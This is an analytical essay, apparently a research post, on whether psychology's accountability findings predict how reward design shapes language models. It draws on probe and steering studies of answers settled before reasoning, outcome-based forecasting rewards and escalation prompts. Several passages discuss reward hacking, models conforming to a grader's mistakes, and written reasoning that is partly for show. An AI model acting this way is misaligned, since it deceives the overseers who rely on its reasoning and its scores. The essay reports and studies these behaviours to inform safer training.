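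This works only against preferences that the graders don't share. Five graders trained on the same human ratings will probably reward the same phrases. Using the phrase also becomes worthwhile again if the model can predict from the problem which grader will score its answer. Answers that score well with most graders may also just be bland. Tetlock and colleagues had to rule out the same possibility for people who expected to meet a stranger.

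Hiding the grader's standard also has a drawback, because the standard may be right. A later part of Arslan's experiment illustrates the trade-off. A language model acting as an auditor read the agents' reports and had to say at which step a fault had entered. In one of the two sets of reports, when no agent had named the right step, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time. After Arslan deleted the clause in which agents named a suspect, it found the right step 45.2% of the time. But when an agent had named the right step, the deletion lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. The auditor didn't answer to the agents, so this was not accountability, but a developer who conceals a standard likewise removes good guidance along with bad.

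To test directly whether uncertainty about the grader makes a model more self-critical, researchers could train one copy of a model with a fixed grader and another with graders drawn at random, then have experts compare the reasoning. No such test seems to have been published. The closest evidence is that graders for written critiques stayed accurate when researchers kept retraining them and became less accurate when they didn't. That evidence concerns how accurate graders remain as the model changes, and doesn't show how uncertainty affects the model.

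### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

People who had taken a stand and expected to defend it wrote more one-sided thoughts. The simplest counterpart for a model is a format that puts the answer first. The reasoning that follows can't affect an answer already written, so rewarding that reasoning trains the model to justify its answers, though it may also change how the model approaches later problems. Reasoning models normally write the answer last, but they may have settled on it earlier.

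Researchers look for this in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the final answer from the activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) did this for five small chat models, using activations from just before the chain of thought began. The table shows averages over the five models. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random case where the model ends up saying yes higher than a random case where it says no, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

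| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this behaviour acceptable? | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

On tasks where reasoning didn't help, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly in advance. The pattern doesn't always hold. Reasoning helped about as much with sport as with logic, but the answers about sport were much easier to predict.

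A model's early answer is also easier to change than a position someone has taken in public. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with a misleading one, every model changed more than half of its correct answers about anachronisms. These were among the answers the probe could predict best, so even an answer that is predictable early seems to remain open to change.

In a second experiment, the researchers pushed the models' activations towards the opposite answer as they wrote, and the models could still produce a defence of that answer. One model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. After the push, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases the stated facts stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Because the researchers kept pushing until the answer was complete, they may partly have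 changed the choice of the final word rather than an earlier decision.

Cox and colleagues explain why models settle on answers early without appealing to psychology. When a model is already confident, reworking the problem uses computing power for little gain, and when its reasoning goes wrong, it may do better to return to its first answer. This strategy is sensible if the first answer is right, but *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that a model can also settle early on a wrong one.

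Chat models might differ from models that developers have trained to reason, and Cox and colleagues had little success in changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Therefore I am. I Think*, which studied whether two small reasoning models would call a tool, such as a search engine. A probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. Shifting the models' activations reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. In one example, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model originally said, correctly, that it couldn't play the song, but with its activations shifted, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

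For one of the models, the researchers could compare runs with and without written reasoning. The strongest push towards calling a tool reversed 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without it on one benchmark, and 53% and 27% on the other. Reasoning did not reduce the reversals, but the push acted on every word, so longer texts gave it more chances to work.

Large reasoning models deliberate more when they need to. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how early the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B could be predicted, either by a probe on the model's internal activations or by another model reading its written reasoning. On MMLU, which mostly requires recall, the probe could predict the answer long before the other model could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions, the accuracy of the two methods rose more nearly together. The gap between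 their rates of increase was 0.417 for R1 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning on hard questions may still have been for show.

Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift. The researchers couldn't consistently match the moment of the shift to the moment of backtracking, but these passages don't seem to be purely stylistic. Larger models also had their answers ready earlier on MMLU, so a task that requires deliberation from one model may not require it from its successor.

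None of these experiments shows that reinforcement learning causes early commitment. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* comes closer because it compared models before and after training that rewarded only their answers. After training, the reasoning often had less effect on the answers, and it tended to matter on the same puzzles as before (a rank correlation of 0.40). Rewarding the reasoning text may therefore improve only that text when a model can answer without reasoning.

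### Training on noisy results

In the human tournament, forecasters judged on results beat those judged on process. Developers can train models on results in much the same way. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. The model read the question and some earlier news headlines, reasoned, and gave a probability. Its reward was

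reward = −(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score with a minus sign, on a scale half as large as the tournament's. The model saw every question once, in order of date, because a second pass would let it memorise what had happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score on 1,265 new questions |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 |
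| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Model after training | 0.190 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |

The trained model's score comes from training on about 110,000 questions, most of them generated automatically, and combining seven forecasts for each test question. After training on 10,000 questions, the best version scored 0.199. Forecasting 50% for every question would score 0.25.

Luck matters less with this many questions. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first forecaster's squared error is only 0.01 lower on average, but on any one question it is either 0.07 lower or 0.13 higher. It takes roughly 340 such questions before her expected lead is twice its standard error. A tournament forecaster could answer at most 137 questions in a season, and the model had hundreds of times as many. The model also doesn't need extra pay for bearing risk.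 One of the usual objections to judging people on results is therefore weaker for models.

The comparison with the tournament has limits. Turtel and colleagues didn't train a version on process, so their study can't show which kind of reward works better. In the larger training runs, their reward also penalised gibberish and missing explanations, and could add a bonus for a good explanation, so it didn't depend on outcomes alone. And the model made one forecast from the headlines it received, whereas people in the tournament looked for information and revised their forecasts for months.

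The details of training mattered as much as the choice to reward results. GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose that an event has a 90% chance, and that one attempt says 90% and another says 100%. If the event happens, the second attempt is better by 0.01, and if it doesn't, the first is better by 0.19. On average, the honest forecast wins:

0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01.

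Dividing by the spread gives the better attempt +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the size of the gap between them. A forecast of 100% then wins nine times out of ten, and the penalty for losing badly the tenth time is no greater than for losing narrowly. Without other safeguards, the model trained by standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for the model trained without the division.

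Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a Brier term for questions with an answer key. The model gives an answer and its confidence *q* that the answer is right, and the reward is

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its average reward by reporting *q* = *p*. That reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Some other scoring rules don't always favor that choice. With a logarithmic rule in place of the Brier term, an answer that is 50% likely to be right, reported with 50% confidence, would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence would earn 0.

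The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining several passages. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points with the Brier term and 37 points with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after training with the correctness reward, and 21 after training with the Brier term.

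Both of these are outcome rewards, because the grader doesn't need to read the reasoning. So we need to know how results are scored, not just that a model or a person is accountable for them. The tournament's forecasters also received Brier scores, which penalize overconfidence. Their success is a reason to expect good forecasts from a Brier reward, but it provides little evidence about a reward that counts only right and wrong answers.

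Later systems are closer to the tournament. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an environment in which agents search for information themselves, forecast events that are still undecided, and receive rewards based on the outcomes. It also mentions a rival system from UniPat AI that uses live questions but rewards the process using a rubric. Training the same model on the same questions with each kind of reward would come close to repeating the tournament.

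### Stress, reputation and responsibility

Some explanations of human behaviour have no established counterpart in training. Häusser and colleagues attributed accountable people's less original product ideas to stress, but a falling reward isn't known to cause stress in a model. Prat's fund managers buy shares to appear skilled, but a model can't build a reputation with a grader that scores each attempt separately. Findings that depend on stress or reputation therefore can't be used to predict how a model will behave, unless something else in training has the same effect.

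A prompt can describe these pressures. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's investment task to OpenAI's o4-mini 2,000 times. After bad results, the model gave a division $4.65 million if the prompt said that the model had made the first investment and that its job depended on sound judgement. It gave $5.18 million if a predecessor had made the first investment. People do the reverse, investing more when they are responsible for the first decision. The prompt combined responsibility with a threat to the model's job, so it isn't clear which mattered, and the model's training data may have included descriptions of Staw's famous experiment.

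The model often escalated under other prompts. When two copies of it discussed the investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of runs, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, was getting divorced and had a child's tuition to pay. It gave that division 69% of the money on average. But the executive's stock options also depended on the division, which was a financial reason to fund it. The model may have been playing the character well, which wouldn't show that it had anything of its own to justify.

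### Psychology or reward design

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argue for learning from experiments on people. They focus on debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks a winner. Debate may help a careful judge reach better conclusions than they would alone, but a biased judge may reward whichever side plays to the bias. Irving and Askell suggest testing this with people as the debaters, so that researchers don't have to wait for models capable enough to debate.

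Irving and Askell's case is strongest where the judge is a person. If a human grader lets the result influence her view of the reasoning, as people did in the experiments on outcome bias, the finding applies to her directly and doesn't have to carry over to the model. Irving and Askell also explain that a model could mislead a judge unintentionally, because a model that learns only from people's approval may not distinguish what is true from what people approve of.

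Someone who believes in reward design can reply that we don't need psychology to predict what training will favour, because we can work it out from the reward, the training method and the model's starting point. The forecasting examples support this view. We can show with a few lines of arithmetic that dividing by the spread of the rewards makes forecasts extreme, which no study of human forecasters would have revealed. Optimisation alone also predicts that models will conform to a fixed grader, so confirming that prediction is not evidence that models resemble people.

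A reward often doesn't determine which of several habits a model will learn. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin at the end of the level, because both earned the same reward in training. Likewise, a model that does what developers intend and one that does what the grader rewards can get identical scores until the two conflict, so the scores don't show which model training has produced. Human findings can suggest what to look for in such cases, for instance whether a model's reasoning becomes one-sided once it has an answer.

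Human findings are less reliable as predictions. The o4-mini result was the opposite of the human one, and language models also did not reproduce people's biased political reasoning. A developer would do better to start from the reward and the training method, then use psychology to choose which of the remaining possibilities to test.

### Six predictions

The second column of the table rates the evidence about people, and the last column gives the evidence about models.

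| Human finding | Strength | Training condition | Expected result | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People adapt to an audience whose views they know | Good: found in the laboratory and among civil servants | The same grader scores every attempt | Reasoning drifts towards the grader's tastes, including its mistakes | Supported by Højmark and colleagues and by cases of reward hacking, though optimisation predicts it too |
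| People criticise their own views more when they don't know the audience's | Moderate: the effect was small | Graders change or come from a varied pool | Less conformity and more checking | No direct test; retraining keeps graders accurate |
| People defend a stand they have taken if they must answer for it | Moderate: the 1989 result holds up better than the work on failing investments | Graders reward reasoning on tasks where the model already has an answer | Better justifications, same answers | Partial: Boppana and colleagues and Cox and colleagues found early answers, but didn't vary the reward |
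| Judging the process helps when people can work out a rule and state it | Mixed: weaker or absent in later experiments | A program checks each step | Sounder reasoning, and perhaps better answers | Reasoning about chess and arithmetic became much sounder, but accuracy hardly changed |
| Judging results improves forecasts over many months | Moderate: one large experiment, with unequal feedback | A Brier reward on thousands of resolved questions | Better forecasts than with a process reward | Turtel and colleagues improved forecasts, but had no process reward to compare |
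| Judging the process helps people abandon failing projects | Very weak: two replications failed | Graders reward reasoning about when to stop | No prediction | Barkett and colleagues tested prompts about responsibility, not training |
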